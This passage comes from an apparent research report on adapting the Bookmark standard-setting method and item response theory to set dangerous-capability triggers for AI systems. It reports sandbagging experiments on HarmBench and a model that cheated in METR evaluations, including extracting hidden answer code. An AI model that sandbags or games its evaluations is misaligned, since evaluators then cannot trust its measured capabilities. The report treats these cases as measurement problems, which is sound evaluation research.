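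The researchers present the agreement as support for the Bookmark cut score, since the model does not use the judges' opinions. The support is limited because both methods set a cut score near the bottom of almost the same scale, so they are bound to classify most people alike. In the earlier adult sample, 306 people were classified as low by the model only and 11 by Bookmark only. Nearly all the disagreement therefore came from the model's higher cut score.

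The researchers also had to choose the number of classes, which could change who was in the lowest class and therefore the cut score. Statistical measures of fit mostly favoured six classes for the students and five for the adults, but the researchers chose four and three, mainly because they wanted every class to contain at least 5 per cent of the sample. The constrained model fitted the answers about as well as the ordinary Rasch model, in which ability varies continuously, so these data don't show that poor readers form a distinct group. The model also doesn't describe what the members of each class can read, so the researchers relied on the Bookmark panel's work for that.

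## Can dangerous-capability tasks be put on one difficulty scale?

A Bookmark panel for AI would need a booklet of tasks ordered by how hard they are for AI systems. Researchers already order tasks this way, including computer security tasks. But the order is least reliable among the hardest tasks, which is where a panel would probably want to set a capability trigger.

### AI models as examinees

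Researchers calibrate AI tasks much like school test items. They run each AI model on each task, record a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, and fit an IRT model to the results. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes this approach with video games as the tasks. Its key assumption is monotonicity, meaning that a more able system always has a better chance of success.

On tasks with many steps, the examinee is usually an agent, meaning an AI model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and use tools. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, performance on such tasks depends as much on the scaffold as on the AI model. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) count each combination of AI model and scaffold as a separate examinee. They fitted the Rasch model to the results of 497 agents, built from 216 AI models and 90 scaffolds,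 on 5,230 tasks. A trigger on such a scale would apply to agents, so an old AI model could cross it when given a better scaffold.

*CWE-bench* (2026) contains something close to the booklet a panel would need, although it focuses on defending software, not attacking it. Eleven agents attempted each of its 250 security tasks four times, and the Rasch model put the tasks and agents on one scale. The strongest group, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a predicted 77 per cent chance of success on the task of median difficulty. The weakest group had 42 per cent. On 66 tasks, even the strongest agent's predicted chance was below 50 per cent, but that number ranged from 48 to 78 when the researchers refitted the model to resampled data.

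### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a capability scale that it updates as new results appear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which uses a formula like the two-parameter model:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here the score is the share of a benchmark that an AI model gets right, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap enough to compare models that never took the same test. The scale's units are a convention, as on a school test. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at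 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index assigns a difficulty to each whole benchmark, not to single tasks. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which an AI model would score 50 per cent on it. If a benchmark includes an attack that a regulator particularly fears, the index can't show how capable a system must be to carry out that attack. A booklet based on the index would have a whole benchmark on each page, and judges would have to decide what a score of 67 per cent on it means for public safety.

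Other researchers have put individual tasks on similar scales. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research and development, adapts Epoch's method so that a task's difficulty is the capability at which an agent passes it half the time. *Messier* (2026) fits the Rasch model to agents' results on individual tasks and compares the resulting ranking of 74 AI models with Epoch's. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

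This agreement is about the order of the AI models, but a Bookmark panel also needs the tasks in order of difficulty. That order is harder to establish because each model may attempt hundreds of tasks, while each task may have results from only a dozen models.

### How many models are enough?

A Rasch difficulty estimate is more precise when more examinees attempt the item and when their abilities are closer to its difficulty. In the best case, where every examinee has an even chance of success, the standard error is two divided by the square root of the number of examinees. That is 0.58 logits with 12 AI models, 0.14 with 192, and 0.02 with the 10,000 students in MacCann and Stanley's sample.

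In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual software works with so few examinees. They took task properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under three IRT models in 18,000 conditions, and tested four estimation methods. The classical methods were sometimes infeasible because the benchmarks had so many tasks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when the set of AI models was small or its abilities didn't follow a normal curve.

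Dangerous-capability tests are likely to have both problems. Few developers have systems near the frontier, and those systems tend to cluster, as the agents in *CWE-bench* did. The simulations may also be optimistic, because their results followed an IRT model exactly, unlike real results.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, are more confident about small samples. They estimated task difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For the benchmarks that didn't involve agents, they used only 12 AI models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, and ran each model up to 32 times per item. The difficulty estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time.

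Repeated runs reduce the role of luck. But they do not add independent examinees, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Suppose each AI model finds a task easier or harder than its ability predicts, by a random amount with a standard deviation of one logit. The standard error of the task's difficulty is then roughly as follows.

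| AI models | Runs of each | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 32 | 0.31 |
| 12 | Unlimited | 0.29 |
| 384 | 1 | 0.11 |

The second and fourth rows have the same number of runs, but the fourth is much more precise because it averages over the quirks of 384 AI models. Leaving out one of the 12 models would typically change the task's estimated difficulty by only about 0.09 logits, so the check that Sun and colleagues used could look reassuring even when the difficulty was quite uncertain.

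### Tasks that nobody has solved

The usual way to estimate a task's difficulty is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the observed results most probable. If we know the AI models' abilities, the Rasch estimate is the difficulty at which their chances of success add up to the number that actually succeeded:

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = number of successes

When no AI model has solved a task, its estimated difficulty must make the models' chances of success add up to zero. No finite difficulty can do this, because every model would still have some chance of success, however small. So if five models with abilities of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 all failed a task, it would have no finite difficulty estimate.

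| Assumed difficulty | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 8 | 99.8% |

If all five fail, raising the difficulty always makes that result more probable, so the estimated difficulty is infinite. If all five succeed, the estimate is minus infinity. One success would give a finite difficulty, about 1.53 logits in this example, but with a standard error of about 1.2 logits.

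Analysts often drop tasks on which every AI model gets the same result. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did so in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, because such tasks can't help to tell the models apart. This makes sense for ranking existing systems, but it would remove some of the most important pages from a Bookmark booklet. A regulator wants a trigger in place before any system reaches it, so the tasks just beyond the trigger may be ones that no system has solved.

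Even when a hard task has a finite difficulty, the estimate can be biased. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few AI models do well on them, so most of the scores are on the flat part of the curve, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score. If the same happened with single tasks, a bookmark placed among those tasks would set the trigger too high, and a dangerous system could stay below it.

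### Priors, predictions and partial success

A prior is a starting assumption about where difficulties usually lie. It stops an estimate from becoming infinite and can make a calibration much more stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, these items kept 38 per cent of their estimated discrimination in the second half without priors, and 76 per cent with them.

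For an unsolved task, however, the estimated difficulty depends largely on the prior. If we assume that difficulties follow a normal curve centred on zero, the most probable difficulty of the task that all five of our AI models failed depends on the spread we choose for that curve.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | Chance of success for the strongest AI model |
|---|---|---|
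| 1 | 1.24 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.89 | 13% |

Every task that all five systems failed has the same row of results, so a Rasch model with the same prior for every task would give all of these tasks the same difficulty. A task slightly beyond the systems' reach would be rated as hard as one that no system will solve for years, and the last pages of the booklet would be in no particular order.

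Staff could also try to predict a task's difficulty from its content. Krsteski and Meyer did this with features such as the length of the task description and how uncertain language models were about each successive word of a written attempt to reason through the task. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated difficulty was 0.40 within benchmarks the predictor had already seen and 0.23 on a new benchmark. If the two are jointly normal, the predictor would put about 64 per cent of pairs of tasks in the right order in the first case and 58 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses richer information about coding tasks, including the test cases and the correct solution, but someone has to know the solution first. Predictions like these could help staff choose which tasks to run, but they are too weak to fix the place of an unsolved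 task in a booklet.

Counting partial success is more promising. Takayama and Shimizu combine right and wrong answers with fractional responses, such as the probability an AI model assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose our five AI models all answer a question wrongly but assign the correct option probabilities of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 per cent. These add up to 0.30, so the equation now has a solution, at a difficulty of about 2.96.

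This doesn't carry over directly to a long task such as breaking into a network, which has no list of options. Some developers also hide the probabilities, which may be unavailable anyway when an AI model reasons before answering. *FrontierCS 2* uses a more suitable measure, based on how far a failed run fell short of a human reference solution. Evaluators could similarly record how many stages of an attack an agent completed. That count would be misleading if the last stage needed a different skill from the others, because agents could complete more of the earlier stages without becoming able to finish.

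Evaluators can also write new tasks for the empty parts of the scale. Sun and colleagues found large difficulty gaps in many benchmarks and rewrote existing items to fill them. Adding three items per benchmark reduced the total size of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39 per cent. They also proved that, in the worst case, no amount of repeated testing will detect an improvement confined to a gap. For a trigger, the most useful additions would be tasks slightly harder than the hardest ones solved so far, so that the next generation of systems would soon solve them and evaluators could estimate finite difficulties for them.

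### One ability or several?

A single order of difficulty also requires the tasks to measure a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at how many abilities safety benchmarks measure. They ran 192 AI models on eight benchmarks and used the 134 with complete, scorable results for this analysis. One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They preferred three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

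The three-factor result is uncertain, because a different version of one of the statistical tests supported two factors, and two of the three factors rest on only two benchmarks each. But a single safety score clearly fits the data badly. AI models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

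These benchmarks measure how safely an AI model behaves, not what it can do. A model that is able to explain how to make a toxin but always refuses would score well on HarmBench. The study therefore doesn't show whether dangerous capabilities form one scale.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, has more direct evidence on capability. Ai2 took the results of 100 AI models on 16 benchmarks, fitted a statistical model that allows for several abilities, and found two main ones, general reasoning and safety. One benchmark, WMDP, tests knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety. Ai2 counted failing or refusing to give this knowledge as the desired response, so the negative correlation means that better reasoners had more of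 it.

The correlation of 0.89 is encouraging for a single scale, but it leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. The AI models, all from March 2025 or earlier, ranged widely in strength, and a wide range tends to raise correlations. Frontier systems that are nearly equal in general reasoning could differ more in what they know about viruses. In addition, WMDP tests knowledge, while a trigger may concern the ability to carry out a plan.

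A developer can also train a system to be unusually good in one area. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a developer trained a system heavily on biology, its position on a general scale could make it look safer than it was.

Separate booklets for biology, chemistry and computer security would reduce this risk. *SecProbe* (2026) compared a model that gave each coding agent a single ability on security tasks with one that gave it separate strengths by programming language and type of weakness. The two models ranked the agents almost identically (correlation 0.98). A single ability may therefore be enough within a narrow field, at least for ranking agents.

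Even a narrow field can include tasks that need two skills at once. Suppose a task requires planning and laboratory knowledge, and one agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting the planning right and a 20 per cent chance of getting the laboratory work right. Another has a 55 per cent chance on each. Their averages are equal, but if the parts are independent, the first agent completes the whole task 18 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, a difference that a single ability score can't represent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls such skills non-compensatory, because strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

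### Results that don't reflect ability

IRT also assumes that examinees are independent, but many AI models are modified copies of the same original. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that 1,000 models from a public leaderboard included only 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of family and size, but considers this harmless for estimating item difficulty. That is reasonable if related models make independent mistakes once we account for their ability. If models in the same family share weaknesses, though, 1,000 models may provide little more information about a task than 50 would.

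Tasks can also depend on one another, like questions about the same reading passage. If five hacking tasks begin with the same way into a network, an agent that can't find it will fail all five. Evaluators could count the shared step as its own task and start the other five with the agent already inside the network.

Refusals are a particular problem for dangerous tasks because they can make a task look harder than it is. Suppose an average agent has an even chance of completing a task when it tries, but refuses half the time. Its success rate falls to 25 per cent, and a calibration that counts refusals as failures puts the task about 1.1 logits too high. AI models probably refuse the most alarming tasks most often, so those tasks would move towards the back of the booklet even if they were easy. Developers can test versions of their own AI models that haven't had refusal training, but outside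 evaluators may not have such versions of every AI model they need for calibration.

A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues imitated this on HarmBench by telling AI models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the AI models behaved this way on every item, their estimated ability shifted by a median of 1.69 logits. A check for odd patterns of answers caught only 35 per cent of these runs, because an AI model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks like an ordinary AI model with a different ability. Comparing the result with an earlier estimate for the same AI model caught 84 per cent, but a system that had sandbagged from the start would have no earlier estimate unaffected by sandbagging.

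Other errors make a task look too easy or too hard for everyone. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for tasks whose estimated difficulty is far from what their content predicts. If a task is unexpectedly easy, its solution may have been in a model's training data, and if it is unexpectedly hard, a broken test environment may have made it impossible. Before an unsolved task goes into a booklet, a person should complete it in the same environment, if that is safe.

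### Hard for models or hard for people

Judges will know more about which tasks people find difficult than about which tasks AI models find difficult. If the order of difficulty were similar for both, human difficulty could help to place the tasks that no AI model has solved on the scale.

The evidence conflicts on whether the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six datasets, using results from over 4,000 AI models for each, and mostly found weak or no correlation with school grade, expert ratings and other human-based measures. *RIDE* (2025) and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found moderate correlations between the difficulty of mathematics problems for AI models and human ratings or labels. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports a much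 closer match between difficulty for AI models and the time people need, on tasks collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

| Source | Measure of difficulty for people | Correlation with difficulty for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| *BRIDGE* | Logarithm of completion time | 0.90 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Reasoning steps, GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.49 |
| Kordi and colleagues | Reasoning steps, MATH problems | −0.08 |
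| *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* | Difficulty labels, two sets of problems | 0.35 and 0.54 |
| *RIDE* | Difficulty ratings | 0.34 |

Part of the explanation may be that METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Almost any measure would put a ten-second task before a ten-hour one. If we kept only tasks whose completion times varied a quarter as much on the logarithmic scale, and the scatter around the line stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.90 to about 0.46, which is within the range of the mathematics results. Human time could therefore separate trivial tasks from very long ones but order the similar tasks around a bookmark poorly.

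Some human measures are also crude. The number of reasoning steps in a written solution may be a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a person, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that different problems are hard for people and AI models.

*BRIDGE* also uses its line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody had timed, including the cybersecurity challenges in the Cybench benchmark. Those estimates come from the AI models' results, so a panel couldn't use them as independent evidence about the order of the tasks.

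Another option is to rate the demands of each task, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* does. Unlike an IRT difficulty, such a rating doesn't depend on which AI models have attempted the task. In an online summary of their study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future AI models will need their own calibration. A rating can also cover a task that no system has solved. But it is only as good as the raters' idea of what makes a task hard for AI. In the ratings Kordi and colleagues used, experts' labels of school science questions as easy, medium or hard correlated only weakly with difficulty for AI models.

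### What to show the panel

When the order of tasks by difficulty for AI models conflicts with their order by human time, the booklet should follow the AI models' results. Staff can convert a bookmark to an ability level only if the pages are in order of difficulty for AI models. A bookmark in an order that averaged the two measures would not correspond to any ability level.

The item map should still list human time and expert ratings beside each task, because they help judges decide how much a capability matters. A task that takes a specialist a week may reveal a serious danger because AI models can do it easily. The map should also give the number of AI models and families that succeeded, the standard error of the location, and whether a person has completed the task. Staff should mark the largest conflicts between the order of difficulty for people and for AI models, so that judges can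 look for a refusal, a leaked solution or a broken environment before they place their bookmarks. If correlations are like those for the mathematics problems, about a third of all pairs of tasks will be in a different order for people, which is too many to discuss.

Tasks that no AI model has solved belong in a separate section at the back of the booklet, with a note that their order is unknown. If a judge decides that her borderline system should be able to do everything in the main section and some of these unsolved tasks, the staff should record her cut score as above the measured range, because any number would come mainly from the prior.

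## What success rate should count when an AI system can try repeatedly?

An AI booklet, like a school booklet, needs a response probability. School panels usually choose 67 per cent, but their pupils take the examination only once. Someone misusing an AI system can often run it on the same task many times, so if one success is enough to cause harm, a system that fails nine times out of ten may still be dangerous.

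### Two readings of 67 per cent

Item 6 of our ten-item test has a location of 1.11 under RP67. This could mean that two-thirds of examinees with an ability of 1.11 answer it correctly. It could also mean that each of those examinees would answer correctly in two-thirds of her attempts, if she could see the item as new each time. Writers on school tests switch between these readings. Kolstad says a high response probability is appealing because people expect mastery to be consistent, which concerns one examinee over many attempts. He then describes the standard as one that a substantial majority of examinees at that ability would meet.

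School data can't show which interpretation is right, because pupils remember items they have already seen. An AI agent can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones, so evaluators can count how often it succeeds at the same task.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

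Luck can't explain this pattern. METR now runs each task six times, and a task with an even chance of success would give six identical results only about 3 per cent of the time. An average of 50 per cent therefore describes the mixture of tasks and may be true of few individual tasks. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 completed every time may still have had a true success rate nearer 90 per cent, which would produce six successes about half the time.

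A Bookmark judge looks at one task at a time, so an average over similar tasks could mislead her badly. The item map could help by listing how many times each AI system completed each task, next to the Rasch model's predicted chance of success.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an AI system has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

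1 − (1 − p)^k

We can solve for the p that gives a 67 per cent chance of at least one success, then convert that p to a Rasch location.

| Attempts | Chance needed on each attempt | Item location compared with RP67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | same |
| 3 | 31% | 1.5 logits lower |
| 10 | 10.5% | 2.9 logits lower |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5.2 logits lower |

The number of attempts a user can make depends partly on who controls the system. A developer can suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, but someone who has downloaded the model can keep trying until they can't afford more computing.

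With ten attempts, the required chance is close enough to 10 per cent to use RP10. A Rasch item's location is its difficulty plus 0.71 under RP67 and its difficulty minus 2.20 under RP10, so switching to RP10 moves every item down by 2.9 logits. On our test, item 6 moves from 1.11 to −1.80. If the panel leaves its bookmark on item 7, the share of examinees above the cut score rises from 13 to 96 per cent.

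Judges should respond by moving their bookmarks later, but judges in the literacy experiment adjusted too little for a change half this size. Judges may also reach the end of the booklet without finding a place for their bookmarks. Under RP10 the hardest item on our test has a location of 0.00, so this would happen to a judge with a standard of 1.30. To cover the same abilities, staff would need tasks about 2.9 logits harder. A borderline system would fail those tasks nine times out of ten, so evaluators would have few successes to use in estimating the tasks' difficulty.

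A low response probability also exaggerates the effect of differences in discrimination. If item 6 had a discrimination of 0.5, its location under RP10 would be −3.99, which would put it on the first page of the booklet, ahead of item 1 at −3.70. A four-option multiple-choice question can't have a location under RP10 unless staff adjust for guessing, because someone who knows nothing succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

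It might be simpler for the judges to keep using RP67 and set a standard for a single attempt. Whoever adopts the trigger could then lower the cut score by 2.9 logits to allow for ten attempts, and say so publicly. That reduction would be too large if ten attempts help less than the formula implies.

### Why ten attempts may be worth less

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason.

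In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried a version of its statistical model that doesn't assume attempts are independent. In this version, all attempts by one AI model at one task share a single chance of success, which can be higher or lower than the task's length would predict. METR drew this shared chance from a beta distribution with mean p and variance 0.1 × p(1 − p). If we apply this to a predicted chance of 10.5 per cent, ten attempts give a 53 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 67 per cent if attempts were independent. The system would need a predicted chance of 15 per cent on each attempt to reach 67 per cent.

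METR chose that variance as one reasonable option, and the GPT-5 results suggest much stronger dependence between attempts. If the agent always completes a third of the tasks, never completes another third and has an even chance on the rest, its chance of completing a randomly chosen task is 50 per cent in one attempt. With ten attempts it is only 67 per cent, because the extra attempts make no difference to two-thirds of the tasks. The formula for independent attempts would give 99.9 per cent for ten attempts.

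Attackers can vary their attempts by changing the instructions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI errors shift systematically with a question's phrasing, the model's settings and the surrounding context, while item response theory treats errors as random. Repeating one prompt averages out the randomness but not the effect of its wording. Since benchmarks usually phrase each question one way, a model that fails a task in every run may succeed when someone words the task differently. Evaluators who want to know what a persistent attacker could achieve should therefore vary the prompt between runs.

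Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows when she has got in. Ten laboratory protocols, of which one works, are less useful to someone who can't tell which one it is. If she can test only three of them, the formula should use three attempts, and a 10.5 per cent chance per protocol gives her a 28 per cent chance of success.

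How much the response probability matters may also depend on how easily results can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have 50 per cent horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90 per cent horizons more like hours or days on the same tasks. If this forecast is even roughly right, a trigger for such tasks would depend mainly on the success rate its writers chose.

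Finally, a failed attempt may alert the victim or get the attacker arrested. Suppose each failure has a chance d of ending the attack. The chance of success within k attempts is then:

p × (1 − qᵏ) / (1 − q), where q = (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p at 10.5 per cent and d at 20 per cent, ten attempts give a 36 per cent chance of success, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 37 per cent. To have a 67 per cent chance overall, the system would need a 29 per cent chance on each attempt. Nobody knows the right value of d for most dangers, and it will vary greatly. An attacker can test malicious software in private as often as she likes, but an attempt on a guarded network could be her last.

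### What evaluators use

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, has the criterion closest to the ten-attempt calculation. It describes sorting tasks into difficulty levels, plotting an AI system's success rate at each level, and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate. The example rate is 10 per cent, which would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, though Irregular doesn't derive the rate this way. Irregular defends the crossing point as a good intuitive marker of where a system has a reasonable ability to solve a task, with the preset rate determining what counts as reasonable.

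Irregular's success rate combines tasks at the same level, so it is open to both readings. A rate of 10 per cent could come from ten tasks that the system completes one time in ten each, or from one task that it always completes and nine that it never does. Irregular recommends running each evaluation several times because AI systems perform inconsistently, and with enough runs the results for individual tasks would distinguish these cases. If a system's true success rate on a task is 10 per cent, it will fail all of its first six runs about half the time. Evaluators would need 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

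METR reports horizons at 50 and 80 per cent. It fits an S-shaped curve to each AI model's successes, using the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For any chance of success p, the horizon is:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the steepness of the model's curve. A shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that when METR first evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

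Those figures are out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the task suite with a larger one, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it corrected a statistical error that had made the curves too shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives newer pairs, taken from METR's data file in October 2026.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
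| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4.8 hours | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, current estimate | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent but behind it at 80, so the choice of success rate could decide which of them crosses a trigger first. This reversal may be noise, though. The confidence intervals overlap at both rates, and METR found that a single steepness shared by all AI models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate one for each. With a shared steepness, the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons would be the same for every model, so changing the success rate couldn't change their order.

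The 80 per cent horizons are probably too low as well. An AI model that occasionally fails very easy tasks gets a shallower curve, which lowers its 80 per cent horizon. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Errors in the estimates of human time also lower the 80 per cent horizon. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and experts estimated the rest.

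METR's curve can't give a reliable time horizon for the strongest systems at Irregular's 10 per cent success rate. The formula gives about 480 hours for Opus 4.6, but none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, including the 50 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a success rate of 80 per cent for computer security tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert that long. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare AI models over time. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Without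 the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

AISI also reports how many complete attacks succeed on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. On one range, taking over a corporate network requires 32 steps. In results published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Neither would meet a 67 per cent criterion on those figures, but an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Ten runs are also too few to measure the rates well, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

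These counts leave out the risk that a failure exposes the attacker, because the networks are undefended and the agent starts with access to them. AISI plans to add active defences. If AISI then ends a run whenever the defenders detect the agent, the share of runs the agent completes will reflect the risk of getting caught, and evaluators won't have to guess d.

The token limit affects what counts as an attempt. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, 40 times its limit for shorter tasks. An agent with that budget can retry a failed step many times within a single run. A trigger that specifies a success rate should also specify the token budget for each attempt, or a developer could change the result by splitting one long run into several short ones.

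### What the choice does to a trigger

As on a school test, raising the response probability without moving the bookmark raises the cut score, so an AI system needs more ability to cross the trigger. With the bookmark on item 7 of our test, a system with an ability of 1.30 crosses the trigger under RP67 but not under RP80. Choosing 80 per cent would therefore delay the safeguards, although it may sound more cautious.

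METR's horizons show how long the delay could be. Suppose a trigger applies to any system that can complete software tasks that take a person eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 crossed it in February 2026 if the required success rate is 50 per cent, but at 80 per cent even Mythos Preview was well short, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast is that a system will reach eight hours at 80 per cent by 2030. The median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, is 2028.

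Both forecasts look too late. AISI calculates that METR's 80 per cent horizons have been doubling about every 4.2 months, and at that rate the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 in about six months. Even so, a trigger set at 80 per cent success would trip most of a year later than one set at 50 per cent, and a developer could train and release several systems in that time.

High reliability is still the right test when the danger depends on consistent success, as when an attacker gets only one chance. It can also be the right test for a long operation, because errors accumulate. If none of the 32 steps on AISI's range could be repeated, an agent would need about a 98.4 per cent chance of success on each step to finish 60 per cent of its runs. A judge should then require far more than 67 per cent for a page that shows a single step, while 10 per cent might be enough for a page that shows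 the whole attack.

A trigger for AI systems that replace human researchers might also need a high success rate. A system that produces one good experiment in ten saves little labour if people have to check all ten. A lower rate could be enough if the results are easy to check automatically. These differences support Kolstad's case for setting the response probability according to the purpose of the test, and they make it unlikely that one value will suit every dangerous capability.

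Very high reliability is hard to measure. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But a low criterion would put safeguards on systems that could rarely do harm, and legitimate users would lose access to them for little benefit.

### Which successes count

The definition of success can matter more than the success rate. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

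| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a larger ratio than any between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons in the earlier table. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, METR believed the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading systems.

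Counting cheating as either success or failure can mislead a panel about what a system could do in the world. If it counts as success, the model gets credit for tasks it may be unable to do, since a real laboratory has no hidden answer file. But the model may have been able to complete the task honestly, and counting the attempt as failure would miss that. In a hacking test, finding an unintended way into the system may also be the skill that worries the evaluators.

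Repeated attempts make undetected cheating more of a problem. Suppose the model can't do a task honestly, but in 2 per cent of runs it cheats and the reviewers miss it. If the evaluators run the task ten times and count it as solved after any success, they have an 18 per cent chance of wrongly recording it as solved. A person should therefore check the successful runs before staff place the task in the booklet, especially when its location depends on only one or two successes.

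## What have AI evaluators done that resembles a Bookmark study?

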